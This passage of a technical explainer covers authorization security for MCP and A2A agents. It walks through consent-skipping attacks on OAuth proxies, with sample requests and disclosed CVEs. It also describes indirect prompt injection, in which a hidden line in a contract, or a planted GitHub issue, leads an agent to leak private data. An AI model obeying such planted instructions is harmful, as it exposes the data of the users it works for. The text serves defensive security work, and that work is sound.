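An MCP server that holds tokens for other services and an assistant that holds Ana's token both have legitimate authority to do what those tokens allow. An attacker who can't steal a token may still be able to trick its holder into using it. Security engineers call a program tricked in this way a confused deputy.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Staff had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, but that directory also held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission,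 and the compiler overwrote the records.

The user had no right to change the billing file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. In Hardy's account, the compiler had "authority stemming from two sources", the user and its own permission, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. A deputy is confused when a request comes from one party, the authority to carry it out comes from another, and nothing checks that the authority was meant for that request.

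Tymshare's engineers added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and permit its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who had no capability for the billing file couldn't pass one to the compiler.

In MCP, the deputy can be a proxy server that acts on consent Ana gave for a different client. It can also be the agent, when it follows instructions in a document it was only supposed to read.

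### How a proxy server skips consent

The signing service at https://sign.example accepts only OAuth clients that its staff have registered by hand. Suppose a vendor wants to make the service available to any MCP client and runs a proxy at https://sign-mcp.example. The vendor registers the proxy once with the signing service and receives the client ID `mcp-proxy`. The proxy acts as the authorization server for MCP clients. It registers the clients, sends their users to the signing service to log in, and issues its own tokens.

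This design is common because few existing login services register unknown clients automatically. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* found that only 27 of the 660 authorization server endpoints it tested did so. With this design, however, the login service can't tell MCP clients apart because they all appear as `mcp-proxy`.

According to Model Context Protocol, the attack requires four conditions to hold together:

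1. The proxy uses one fixed client ID at the other company's authorization server.
2. The proxy lets MCP clients register dynamically.
3. The other company's authorization server sets a cookie after the user's first consent and later skips the consent page.
4. The proxy doesn't ask for its own consent for each client before it forwards the user.

Ana has already connected her assistant through the proxy. She saw the signing service's consent page and agreed, and her browser now holds a cookie that records her consent for `mcp-proxy`. The attacker begins by registering a client with the proxy:

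```http
POST /register HTTP/1.1
Host: sign-mcp.example
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "client_name": "Example Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://evil.example/callback"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
}
```

The proxy returns a new client ID, `c-7781`. The attacker then sends Ana a link, perhaps in an email about a contract that awaits her signature:

```text
https://sign-mcp.example/authorize
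  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=c-7781
  &redirect_uri=https%3A%2F%2Fevil.example%2Fcallback
  &code_challenge=<computed from the attacker's own verifier>
  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &state=<chosen by the attacker>
```

When Ana clicks, the attack proceeds without further action from her:

1. The proxy redirects her browser to the signing service, using the client ID `mcp-proxy`.
2. The signing service finds the cookie, skips the consent page and sends a code to the proxy.
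3. The proxy exchanges that code for a signing token and stores the token under Ana's account.
4. The proxy creates its own code for `c-7781` and sends it to https://evil.example/callback.
5. The attacker exchanges this code, with the matching PKCE verifier, for an access token from the proxy.

The payload of the attacker's token could be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://sign-mcp.example",
  "sub": "ana@sign.example",
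  "aud": "https://sign-mcp.example",
  "client_id": "c-7781",
  "scope": "signatures:read"
}
```

The proxy issued this token for itself, so the signature, issuer and audience are all correct. PKCE doesn't help because the attacker started the login. The attacker never sees the signing service's own token, but the proxy will use it for any tool call that arrives with the token above. Ana consented only for the assistant, but the signing service recorded her consent for `mcp-proxy`, which let the proxy use it for the attacker.

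### The defences and what each one stops

The Model Context Protocol requires proxies to use three main defences together. Each stops a different version of the attack, and an attacker can get around any one of them used alone.

| What the attacker does | Defence | Where the attack stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registers a new client and sends Ana the proxy's login link | Consent recorded for each client | At the proxy, before it redirects Ana to the signing service |
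| Uses the assistant's approved client ID with a different return address | Exact matching of redirect addresses | At the proxy, when it reads the request |
| Approves the proxy's consent page personally and sends Ana the link that follows it | State cookie set only after approval | At the proxy's callback, before it issues a code |

#### Consent for each client

Before forwarding a user, the proxy has to check whether that user has approved the client. If not, it shows its own consent page with the client's name, the permissions the client wants at the signing service and the address that will receive the result. The address matters most here because the attacker registered under the name "Example Assistant". Ana might notice `evil.example`, but a page that showed only the name would mislead her.

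Ana logs in at the signing service only after this step, so the proxy usually doesn't know yet who is at the browser. It may therefore store her decision in a cookie, which it must sign or tie to a record on the server. The cookie has to name the approved client. If it records only that the user has consented, the proxy repeats the signing service's mistake of skipping consent for clients she hasn't approved. The proxy must also prevent other websites from loading the consent page in a frame, where an attacker could disguise the approval button.

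#### Exact redirect matching

Once Ana has approved the real assistant, an attacker's link with its client ID and the return address `https://evil.example/callback` would skip the consent page. The proxy therefore has to refuse any return address that doesn't match the registered one character for character. This check doesn't stop an attacker who registers their own client, because the hostile address is then the registered one.

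#### The state cookie

A consent page protects Ana only if her browser has to go through it. The attacker can open the login link in their own browser, approve `c-7781` and copy the signing service address the proxy redirects them to. If Ana opens that address, she never sees the proxy's consent page, and the signing service skips its own because she consented earlier.

The remedy is to tie the login to the browser where someone approved it. After the approval, the proxy generates a random `state` value, stores it in a cookie in that browser and includes it in the redirect to the signing service. When a browser returns to the callback address, the proxy checks that the `state` in the request matches the one in the cookie. Ana's browser sends the attacker's `state` but has no matching cookie, so the proxy stops before it issues a code. Each value should work only once and expire after about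 ten minutes.

The proxy must not set the cookie any earlier. If it set it as soon as someone opened the login link, the cookie would show only that the browser had loaded the page, and the attacker could get one into Ana's browser by sending her the link.

Even a correctly timed consent cookie doesn't protect Ana if the attacker can copy their own into her browser. Obsidian Security showed how this could work with the MCP server of Wix, a website builder. A page on one subdomain can normally set cookies for its sibling subdomains, so an attacker who controls any subdomain of wix.com could plant the cookie. Obsidian Security assumed such a takeover and simulated it on its own machine, so the test doesn't show that Wix had a vulnerable subdomain. Starting the cookie's name with `__Host-` prevents this attack, because browsers then accept the cookie only from the exact host that will read it.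 The Model Context Protocol requires this prefix for consent cookies.

#### The return address inside the state

When Ana comes back from the signing service, the proxy has to send the code to the right MCP client. Some proxies write the client's return address into the `state` value in a form that anyone can decode. An attacker can then start a login, replace the address inside `state` and send Ana the altered link. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server for managing database projects that accepted an altered `state` and would have sent the victim's code to the attacker. The attacker didn't have to register a client. The proxy should use a random `state` and keep the return address in its own records.

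#### Limits on registration

Obsidian Security also saw operators stop the attack at the registration step. Their proxies accept only return addresses on localhost, addresses that open a known desktop program, and domains the operator has approved, so the attacker can't register https://evil.example/callback. This is a strong additional defense, but it blocks new web-based clients until the operator approves them, and it doesn't prevent localhost impersonation.

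### Whether metadata documents remove the attack

The second of the four conditions is dynamic registration, which Client ID Metadata Documents are replacing. It would be convenient if the change ended the attack, but an attacker can publish a document too:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://evil.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Example Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://evil.example/callback"],
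  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
}
```

The document is valid because the identifier matches the address of the file and the return address is on the list. If the proxy accepts any client with a valid document and asks for no consent of its own, the rest of the attack works as before. The signing service still receives `mcp-proxy` as the only client identifier, along with Ana's cookie. An attacker needs a way to get an accepted identifier for an unknown client, and dynamic registration is only one way to do that.

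The documents give the proxy better information. *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025), the proposal that brought the method into MCP, argues that a document binds the return addresses to the client's domain. An attacker can't add https://evil.example/callback to the file at https://assistant.example/client.json without breaking into that site. The attacker also has to control a domain, which is a small obstacle, though dynamic registration requires nothing. *Weaponize the MCP* (hi120ki) notes that Google asks for a company name as well as a domain when developers register an application by hand.

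The name and logo in the document don't prove the client's identity. Parecki and Smith (2026), in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, the November draft of the underlying standard, warn that a malicious client can copy those of a better-known one. They recommend that the consent page show the host name of the client's identifier, and suggest an extra warning for the first 100 users of a new client or for recently registered domains. A proxy without a consent page can't show Ana the host name or the warning.

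An operator who accepts documents only from approved domains blocks the attack. If a server accepts any client with an HTTPS address, the documents provide little protection unless the server also asks for consent.

Model Context Protocol's current authorization specification requires proxies with a fixed client ID to obtain consent for each "dynamically registered client". A developer who reads this literally could conclude that clients with metadata documents are exempt. The security guidance requires consent for each client, without limiting this to dynamically registered ones. The draft standard supports the broader requirement, since an authorization server that reuses an earlier decision must tie it to one client identifier and one resource. The proxy has to apply that rule because the signing service receives only the client ID `mcp-proxy` and so can't apply it usefully.

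Obsidian Security expects the documents to help in a different way, by making the proxy unnecessary. If the signing service accepted them itself, it could offer its own MCP server, where Ana's assistant would appear under its own identifier. That would remove the first condition. Only three of the 78 MCP authorization servers that Obsidian Security tested supported the documents.

### Disclosed cases

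FastMCP, a Python framework for building MCP servers, had the flaw twice. An advisory of 29 October 2025, which CIRCL reproduces, describes the basic attack with Microsoft's Entra ID as the login service. A victim who has used the server before clicks a link and sees no prompt, and the authorization code goes to the attacker's site. Version 2.13.0 fixed it.

By the following spring, FastMCP's proxy showed a consent page, but a tester found that an attacker could bypass it. According to GitHub's *GHSA-RWW4-4W9C-7733* (2026), the attacker approved the page in their own browser, captured the redirect to GitHub's login and sent it to the victim. The callback handler accepted any valid pair of `state` and authorization code without checking that the same browser had given consent. The tester confirmed the attack only with GitHub, but other login services used the same callback handler, so any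 that skip their consent page for returning users would also have allowed it. The advisory (CVE-2026-27124) appeared on 31 March 2026, and FastMCP 3.2.0 contains the fix.

The MCP specification had added guidance on the missing check four months earlier. A server that shows a consent page can still be vulnerable without that check, so a reviewer should test for both flaws. The first test is to open a new client's link in a browser with an existing consent, and the second is to move a login from one browser to another halfway through.

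Square, a payments company, had the same weakness in its MCP server. According to Obsidian Security, which reported it along with flaws at other companies in July and August 2025, the server asked for consent but didn't tie that consent to the browser. In a demonstration, one click on a prepared link produced a token for the victim's account. The researchers could then use the server's general-purpose tool for calling Square's API to reach merchant profiles, transaction histories and bank account details. Anyone who had authorized the server was exposed.

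Square had already restricted the return addresses that new clients could register, after an earlier report of the problem. Existing clients kept their old addresses, so the attack still worked with a client that an attacker had registered before the change. The vendors completed their fixes in late September. An operator who tightens registration should also delete or recheck every existing registration.

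In the same research, Obsidian Security found that another company, which it doesn't name, had no consent page at either layer. The company's server also used token passthrough, and the token contained the user's name and access key. An attacker who obtained the token could call the company's internal interface without going through the MCP server.

### When the agent is the deputy

Proxy attacks depend on a login flaw that a developer can fix, but an agent can be a confused deputy even when every login is sound.

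Suppose one of Ana's suppliers, Acme, exchanges drafts with her company through a folder called `shared/acme`. Someone at Acme adds a line in white text to a contract, telling the reader to copy the prices from other suppliers' contracts into that folder. Ana asks her assistant to summarise the contract. The model receives her request and the contract's text as one sequence of words, and nothing reliably marks the hidden line as something to read and not obey. If the model follows it, the assistant opens the other contracts and makes this call:

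```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 31, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "save_file",
            "arguments": {"path": "shared/acme/notes.txt",
                          "content": "<prices from the other contracts>"}}}
```

Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's instruction reaches the model through material that the agent processes. The files server runs its usual checks on the call:

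| Check | What the files server finds | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature and issuer | The company's authorization server signed the token | Passes |
| Audience | `https://mcp.example.com` | Passes |
| Expiry | The token has 20 minutes left | Passes |
| Scope | `files:write`, which Ana approved last week for a summary | Passes |
| Object | Ana may write to `shared/acme` | Passes |
| Proof of possession, if the server requires it | The assistant signed the request with its own key | Passes |

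No check failed. The real assistant sent the request with a token that Ana had granted, and the request would have been identical if she had asked for this file herself. Token exchange wouldn't change the result, because the new token would correctly show that the files server is acting for Ana. As with Hardy's compiler, the authority came from one party and the instruction from another.

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated such an attack through GitHub's official MCP server, using accounts it had set up itself so that no real data was lost. The researchers planted an instruction in an issue, a kind of bug report, in a public code repository. The repository's owner then asked an agent to look at the open issues. The agent followed the planted instruction, read the owner's private repositories and published what it found in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone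 could view. The exposed details included private projects, a planned move abroad and a salary. The owner's token allowed both the reading and the publishing, so GitHub couldn't have prevented the leak by fixing a bug in its token checks.

### How often planted instructions succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models working as agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and met conditions for concealing it. Of over 271,000 attempts, 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%.

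These percentages don't measure the chance that a given hostile contract will fool Ana's assistant. Participants could see the whole conversation, which a supplier normally can't, and this raises the rates. But the concealment requirement lowers them by excluding attacks that would have done damage in plain view, and so does counting the many failed drafts people wrote while looking for attacks that worked.

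An attacker can also try more than once. If attempts were independent, 200 attempts against a model with a 0.5% attack success rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so the actual chance may differ. In the competition, attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on others in 44% to 81% of transfer tests, so an attacker can reuse one text against many models. The researchers found that a model's resistance depended more on its family and training method than on its general capability, so a company can't assume that a more capable model will be safer.

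Model developers now publish tests of their own. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the security company Gray Swan collected 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal agents. It replayed each session from the point where the hostile text appeared, and used an automated attacker to write that text. The text had to be somewhere an outsider could reasonably put it. The report cautions against comparing models on such results because the automated attacker had been trained against Claude models. Each attack had to succeed in a single turn, so the test doesn't cover an attack like Acme's, in which the agent has to read several contracts before writing a file.

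### Defences against hostile instructions

#### Narrower scopes

If Ana's token had only `files:read`, the files server would refuse the `save_file` call, and step-up authorization would begin. Ana has just asked for a summary, so a request for permission to save a file looks reasonable, and she may approve it. A narrow scope works best if the client tells her which operation led to the request, or if the company's policy rules out write access for this assistant.

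Read-only access doesn't prevent a leak if the assistant has another way to send data out, such as an email server or the ability to open web addresses. The files server receives only read requests and the email server receives only a message, each with a valid token. Whoever reviews the permissions has to look at all the assistant's connections together.

Scopes such as `files:read` can also cover far more files than a task needs. Ana may be able to open 4,000 contracts when this task needs only one. If the company's rules engine limited the assistant to Acme's folder during the task, the hidden instruction could reach only what Acme already knows. But a person or program has to set that limit before the model reads the contract, and a task like finding every contract that expires this year requires access to nearly all of them.

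#### Approval of single actions

The assistant can also stop before a risky call and ask Ana. Doyensec's *The MCP AuthN/Z Nightmare* (2026), research that the access-control company Teleport sponsored, calls for explicit protection of high-risk or irreversible actions. It objects to agents that choose and run tools without the user's consent to each action. For Acme's attack, a useful prompt would look something like this:

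```text
Example Assistant wants to save a file.

Location:        shared/acme/notes.txt
Who can read it: your company and 3 people at Acme
Content:         2,140 characters (show all)

[ Allow once ]   [ Refuse ]
```

Ordinary code has to build this prompt from the actual arguments. If the model writes the description, the hidden instruction can influence that too, and Ana might read "Save summary". Her approval should apply only to these exact arguments, so the model can't change the path or the content afterwards.

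If the prompt appears only in the assistant, the files server has to trust that the assistant really asked Ana. For a more dangerous action, such as deleting a contract under legal hold, the server could refuse to act until she confirms on the server's own page, which it can open through URL-mode elicitation. The model can't click on that page unless the agent also controls her browser.

Frequent prompts are the main weakness of this defence. If the assistant reads 40 contracts, saves one summary and asks for approval of all 41 calls, Ana will soon approve them without reading, or choose an option to allow everything, which Invariant Labs noted many users already did. If it asks only when data will leave the company or an action can't be undone, she sees one prompt and has a reason to read it. Even then, she could miss two prices in a long summary. Nobody is available to approve the nightly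 job's calls, so its permissions have to be safe without approval. An agent working over A2A can pause its task until someone decides.

#### Separate sessions

Acme's attack needs three things in the same session: private data, text from an outsider and a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. Removing any one of them stops the attack. Invariant Labs recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session, so that an instruction in a public repository couldn't make the agent read a private one.

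For Ana, the assistant could open each supplier's contract in a separate session, with a token limited to that file and no other tools. The session would return only an expiry date, and ordinary code would check that the result is a date before passing it on. An instruction hidden in the contract could still make the date wrong, but it couldn't reach the other contracts or be passed on to the next session, as it could if the result were a free-text summary.

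The tokens have to be separate as well, because if two conversations share a token for all of Ana's files, only the assistant's own code keeps them apart.

The drawback is that some useful work becomes impossible or clumsy. Ana may want the assistant to compare Acme's contract terms with those of its competitors, which requires having the contracts in one place. But a supplier's contract is both private data and text written by an outsider. The assistant could compare them in a session that can't write to shared folders, send messages or open web addresses, and show the result only to Ana. This keeps the data inside, but Ana has to send anything on herself.

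### Whether authorization can solve the problem

Doyensec considers strict validation enough to prevent most of the weaknesses it lists in MCP's login flow, but says that prompt injection "requires a different approach". A server can check only the request it receives, and the request that Acme caused is the same as one that Ana might have made. Even with more claims in the token, the files server couldn't determine why the model saved that file. The attack works because the model doesn't reliably separate instructions from the material it reads, and only changes to the model or to the agent around it can affect that.

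If even the most resistant model in the competition sometimes fails, a company needs authorization to limit the damage when its agent follows hostile instructions. That damage depends on what the agent's tokens allow. Better training makes failures less frequent but doesn't limit what the agent can access when it fails.

Hardy would probably have rejected the division between cause and containment. He saw the compiler's excess authority as the cause, and his remedy was to supply the authority for each request with the request itself. This only partly works for agents. Tymshare's user named one output file, so a capability for that file would have covered the request exactly. Ana names a goal and lets the model choose the files, so her grant has to cover everything the model might reasonably need. The grant can be almost as narrow as Hardy's if she wants a summary of one contract, but if she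 asks the assistant to go through all her contracts and tell the suppliers what needs renewing, it has to include both the private data and the means of sending it out. An attacker can then use hostile text to misuse any access the task requires.

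## Access granted by an employer's identity provider

So far Ana has approved each connection herself, one server at a time. AI Beat (2026) calculates that if 500 people each connect 12 MCP servers, they go through 6,000 separate approvals. The employer's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins, takes no part in them. According to the minutes of an IETF (2025) meeting, the provider handles Ana's login to the first application but has no record of that application's onward access to others. An administrator therefore has no list of the 6,000 grants. When Ana leaves, someone has to find and revoke her grants at up to 12 services.

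The Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension to MCP moves the decision about access to the employer's identity provider. An administrator approves a server once for a group of employees, and their clients then connect without a consent page. *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* (Parecki, 2025) proposed the method, and *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced on 18 June 2026 that the extension was stable. Okta, which sells identity software, calls the same pattern Cross App Access.

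### From single sign-on to an access token

The extension is meant for services outside the company. Ana's files server relies on a login service that her company controls, so administrators can set the rules there directly. The signing service is a better example. Suppose it now runs its own MCP server at https://mcp.sign.example, with an authorization server at https://login.sign.example. Ana's company has an identity provider at https://idp.example.com. Both the assistant and the signing service already accept its logins, which the method requires.

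It also suits only some clients. The draft standard behind the extension, by Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, recommends it only for clients that can keep a credential confidential. The desktop assistant has no credential of its own, so assume that the company uses a hosted edition with a private key. The procedure is as follows:

1. Ana logs in to the assistant through single sign-on. The assistant receives an ID token and keeps it.
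2. The assistant sends the ID token to the identity provider and requests an ID-JAG (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant) for the signing service.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy and returns the ID-JAG or an error.
4. The assistant presents the ID-JAG to the signing service's authorization server and authenticates as itself.
5. The authorization server returns an ordinary access token, which the assistant sends to the MCP server.

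Ana sees only the first step. According to Anthropic, a 401 from the MCP server starts the exchange in Claude, which then repeats the call without showing a prompt. A server that accepts anonymous requests never sends a 401, so the exchange never starts and the extension has no effect.

The second step is a token exchange with a new type of token as its result:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: idp.example.com
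Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

audience=https%3A%2F%2Flogin.sign.example
&grant_type=urn%3Aietf%3Aparams%3Aoauth%3Agrant-type%3Atoken-exchange
&scope=signatures%3Aread
&requested_token_type=urn%3Aietf%3Aparams%3Aoauth%3Atoken-type%3Aid-jag
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.sign.example
&subject_token=<Ana's ID token>
&subject_token_type=urn%3Aietf%3Aparams%3Aoauth%3Atoken-type%3Aid_token
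&client_assertion_type=urn%3Aietf%3Aparams%3Aoauth%3Aclient-assertion-type%3Ajwt-bearer
&client_assertion=<a JWT signed with the assistant's key>
```

The identity provider must confirm that it issued the ID token to the client now making the request. It then applies rules about groups, roles, clients and scopes. WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026) repeats an example from the extension, in which engineers get read-only access to source code through their editor and marketing staff can read and write internal documents. The provider may also grant fewer scopes than the client requested.

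For the fourth step, the assistant sends the ID-JAG in a field called `assertion`, with the grant type `urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:jwt-bearer`.

### What an ID-JAG contains and who checks it

Decoded, the header and payload of Ana's ID-JAG could be:

```json
{
  "alg": "ES256",
  "kid": "idp-3",
  "typ": "oauth-id-jag+jwt"
}
{
  "iss": "https://idp.example.com",
  "sub": "u-70312",
  "email": "ana@example.com",
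  "aud": "https://login.sign.example",
  "resource": "https://mcp.sign.example",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/hosted.json",
  "scope": "signatures:read",
  "jti": "5f0c2e91",
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796115900
}
```

| Value | What the identity provider does | What the signing service's authorization server checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `typ` | Marks the token as an ID-JAG | The value is exactly `oauth-id-jag+jwt` |
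| `iss` and signature | Signs with its own key | It trusts this issuer for this customer, and the signature is valid |
| `sub` | Uses the identifier it would send when Ana logs in to the signing service | The identifier leads to Ana's account |
| `aud` | Names the authorization server | The value is its own issuer address, with no other entries |
| `client_id` | Names the assistant as the signing service knows it | The same client has authenticated for this request |
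| `resource` | Checks that policy lets Ana use this server | It issues tokens for this server |
| `scope` | Removes permissions that policy forbids | Its own rules allow these permissions |
| `exp` | Sets a short lifetime, here five minutes | The time has not passed |

The signing service's MCP server checks none of this. It receives an access token and validates it in the usual way.

The identity provider issues both the ID token and the ID-JAG, but the ID token is for the assistant and the ID-JAG is for the signing service's authorization server. The assistant can use the ID-JAG only to request an access token from that authorization server, which issues the access token for use at the MCP server. Developers can easily confuse the ID-JAG with the access token because the identity provider returns the ID-JAG in a field named `access_token`, as the token exchange standard requires. The accompanying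 `token_type` is `N_A`, and an MCP server should refuse an ID-JAG sent as a bearer token.

### Common mistakes

WorkOS lists confusion between `audience` and `resource` as the most common early error. If a developer puts the MCP server's address in both, the authorization server has to reject the ID-JAG. The more dangerous mistake is for the authorization server to skip the audience check, because it could then accept an ID-JAG that Ana's assistant had sent to a different vendor. The `client_id` check gives some protection, because that vendor would also have to authenticate as the assistant.

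The draft makes the `resource` claim optional, but the MCP extension requires the authorization server to restrict the access token to the server named in that claim. If the claim is missing, the authorization server should use a fixed default or refuse to issue a token. It should never take the value from the client's request, because the client can put any address there.

#### Linking the ID-JAG to an account

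The authorization server also has to work out which of its accounts belongs to `u-70312`. An email address is a poor key because it can be reassigned. If Ana leaves and a new colleague gets ana@example.com, a service that matches by email would give the new colleague Ana's old account.

Trusting an issuer too widely is worse. Suppose the signing service also trusts the identity provider of another customer, Borealis. An administrator at Borealis creates a user with Ana's email address and requests an ID-JAG. The signature, audience and client are correct. If the signing service searches all its accounts for that address, it issues a token for Ana's account, which belongs to a different company.

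The service should therefore tie each issuer to one customer and search only that customer's accounts. Some identity providers use one issuer address for many customers, and a `tenant` claim then distinguishes them. The guidance in Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* is to identify users by `sub` and use the email address only to find accounts that predate the extension:

```python
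def find_account(jag):
    issuer = (jag["iss"], jag.get("tenant"))
    customer = customers.by_issuer(issuer)      # refuses unknown issuers
    account = customer.accounts.by_subject(issuer, jag["sub"])
    if account is None:
        account = customer.accounts.by_email(jag.get("email"))
        if account is None or account.subject is not None:
            raise NeedsAdministrator()
        account.link(issuer, jag["sub"])
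    return account
```

The code stops if the email address belongs to an account that already has a different `sub`. WorkOS notes that the specification gives no rule for this case and that account takeovers can result from it. A service may also create accounts for new users, but it should first check for an existing one. WorkOS warns that otherwise one employee ends up with two identities.

#### Client identifiers and reuse

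Dynamic registration doesn't work with Claude's version of the extension because the identity provider writes a fixed `client_id` into every ID-JAG, and a dynamically created identifier would never match it. If the assistant has different identifiers at the identity provider and the signing service, the identity provider has to record both. A Client ID Metadata Document avoids this.

Advice conflicts on whether an authorization server should accept the same ID-JAG twice. Parecki and colleagues let a client present it again to get a new access token, and WorkOS warns that rejecting repeats breaks clients. The sample authorization server in MCP's Python SDK rejects them. The SDK's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, tells clients to fetch a new ID-JAG for every exchange, which works with either kind of server. The difference rarely matters when an ID-JAG lasts five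 minutes and an access token lasts an hour, because the ID-JAG expires before the access token does.

The SDK's client for this flow won't start without a configured issuer, the setting that its other automated clients still treat as optional.

### Who supports it

The extension is useful only if the identity provider, the client and the MCP server's authorization server all support it. Okta was the first identity provider to support it. According to Posta, Pathan and Kobler in *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth*, Okta's support is in early access, and Keycloak, an open-source identity system, can accept ID-JAGs experimentally but can't yet issue them. A company that uses another provider should check whether that provider issues ID-JAGs before planning around the extension.

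Anthropic offers the extension as a beta in Claude, Claude Code and Cowork for customers on the Team and Enterprise plans, according to *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*. Model Context Protocol also lists Visual Studio Code as a client that supports it. The first servers to support it came from Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase, and Slack was working on support.

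If a company's clients don't support this flow, it can use a gateway such as Agentgateway, an open-source proxy that performs both exchanges for them. The clients then need only ordinary single sign-on. However, the gateway holds the credentials for both exchanges and handles users' identity tokens, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

The MCP extension is stable, but the IETF draft it builds on is not yet a standard. Revision 04, from the IETF's OAuth working group, is dated 21 May 2026 and expires on 22 November 2026. Every draft lapses after six months unless its authors post a new revision. According to minutes of an IETF (2026) meeting in March, Parecki planned no significant changes and thought the draft was close to the working group's final review. The draft was on the group's agenda again on 23 July. Claim names can still change, so implementers should check for a newer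 revision.

### Administrator consent and user consent

The argument for administrator consent is strongest when the data belongs to the company. Ana may not know whether an assistant's vendor meets her employer's security rules, and 500 employees will not all make the same decision. With the extension, the company applies one policy to everyone. The company can also require that a service connect only through the identity provider, which keeps employees from accidentally linking a personal account to a work tool.

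If the signing service accepts only ID-JAGs from the company's users, the consent-skipping attack on proxies also fails, because an attacker has no login link to send. But WorkOS expects most services to keep the ordinary consent route for clients that can't use the extension, and the attack remains possible on that route.

However, Ana can no longer notice an excessive request and refuse it. When the MCP server requires more scopes, the client repeats the exchange in the background, and only the policies of the identity provider and the authorization server can prevent the client from getting them. A mistake in a policy also affects everyone it covers at once.

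Automatic connection can make hostile instructions more dangerous. Model Context Protocol promotes a setup that connects employees' servers at first login. If Ana needs only three of the 12 servers, her assistant still starts with access to all 12, so an instruction hidden in a contract can do more damage. Administrators can limit this risk by approving servers for narrow groups. The assistant can also still ask Ana before a risky action, because the extension replaces only the consent to connect. Parecki (2026) has proposed an addition to this type of grant, with use cases that include approving high-risk transactions.

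Central control also makes the company dependent on its identity provider. If the provider is down, clients can't get new ID-JAGs and lose access as their tokens expire. An attacker who controls the provider could issue ID-JAGs for any employee, but could get in anyway because the services already trust the provider for logins. Sander (2025), in *Is IETF's ID-JAG the AI Agent Identity Solution?*, objects that large companies often have several identity providers, not the single shared one that ID-JAG assumes. The draft allows a service to trust more than one, but someone has to configure each.

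The identity provider's audit log also covers less than some descriptions suggest. It records that the provider allowed the assistant to connect to the signing service on Ana's behalf. MCP traffic doesn't pass through the provider, so the log can't show which tools the assistant called or what data it read.

### When an employee leaves

If Ana leaves and an administrator disables her account at the identity provider, the provider immediately stops issuing new ID-JAGs for her. However, an access token that the MCP server checks locally still works until it expires, and the assistant could also hold an unused ID-JAG and exchange it for another access token. Her access could therefore last for up to the lifetime of the ID-JAG plus that of the access token, although Model Context Protocol's documentation says that revocation at the identity provider takes effect "immediately across all MCP clients".

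| Lifetime of the access token | Longest access after the account is disabled, with a five-minute ID-JAG |
| --- | --- |
| 24 hours, as in the IETF draft's example | 24 hours and 5 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 5 minutes, as in the Python SDK's sample | 10 minutes |

Anthropic explains more accurately that renewal needs no action from the user, so administrators can shorten token lifetimes and a departing employee's access ends sooner. Shorter lifetimes also increase traffic. If all 500 employees used all 12 servers continuously, the identity provider would issue 6,000 ID-JAGs an hour with 60-minute tokens and 72,000 an hour, or 20 a second, with five-minute tokens.

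These limits hold only if the authorization server issues no refresh token with the access token, as the draft recommends. With a refresh token, the assistant could keep renewing Ana's access without contacting the identity provider again. The identity provider must also check the current state of her account at each exchange, because an ID token from that morning may still be valid.

Adopting the extension doesn't cancel permissions that employees granted earlier. If Ana had already connected the signing service through an ordinary consent page, the assistant may still have a refresh token from that login, and disabling her account at the identity provider doesn't revoke it. The company has to revoke those older grants at each service.

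## How agents authenticate and authorize each other under A2A

The assistant has found the contracts that expire this year and now needs to send one to the specialist agent for review. Suppose an outside law firm runs the specialist at https://review.example. MCP's login procedure doesn't apply, because A2A lets the firm choose how callers identify themselves. The assistant has to learn the firm's requirements from the Agent Card and meet them before it sends the contract.

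### From the Agent Card to the first request

The assistant fetches the card from a standard address, https://review.example/.well-known/agent-card.json. It could also get the card from a registry or from its own configuration. The card, shortened here, could be:

```json
{
  "name": "Contract Review Agent",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://review.example/a2a/v1",
    "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
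    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "securitySchemes": {
    "firm-login": {
      "oauth2SecurityScheme": {
        "flows": {
          "authorizationCode": {
            "authorizationUrl": "https://login.review.example/authorize",
            "tokenUrl": "https://login.review.example/token",
            "scopes": {
              "contracts:review": "Read and comment on contracts",
              "contracts:amend": "Send amended contracts to the other party"
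            },
            "pkceRequired": true
          }
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "securityRequirements": [
    {"schemes": {"firm-login": {"list": ["contracts:review"]}}}
  ],
  "skills": [
    {"id": "review-contract", "name": "Review a contract"},
    {"id": "amend-contract", "name": "Amend a contract and send it",
     "securityRequirements": [
       {"schemes": {"firm-login": {"list": ["contracts:review", "contracts:amend"]}}}
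     ]}
  ],
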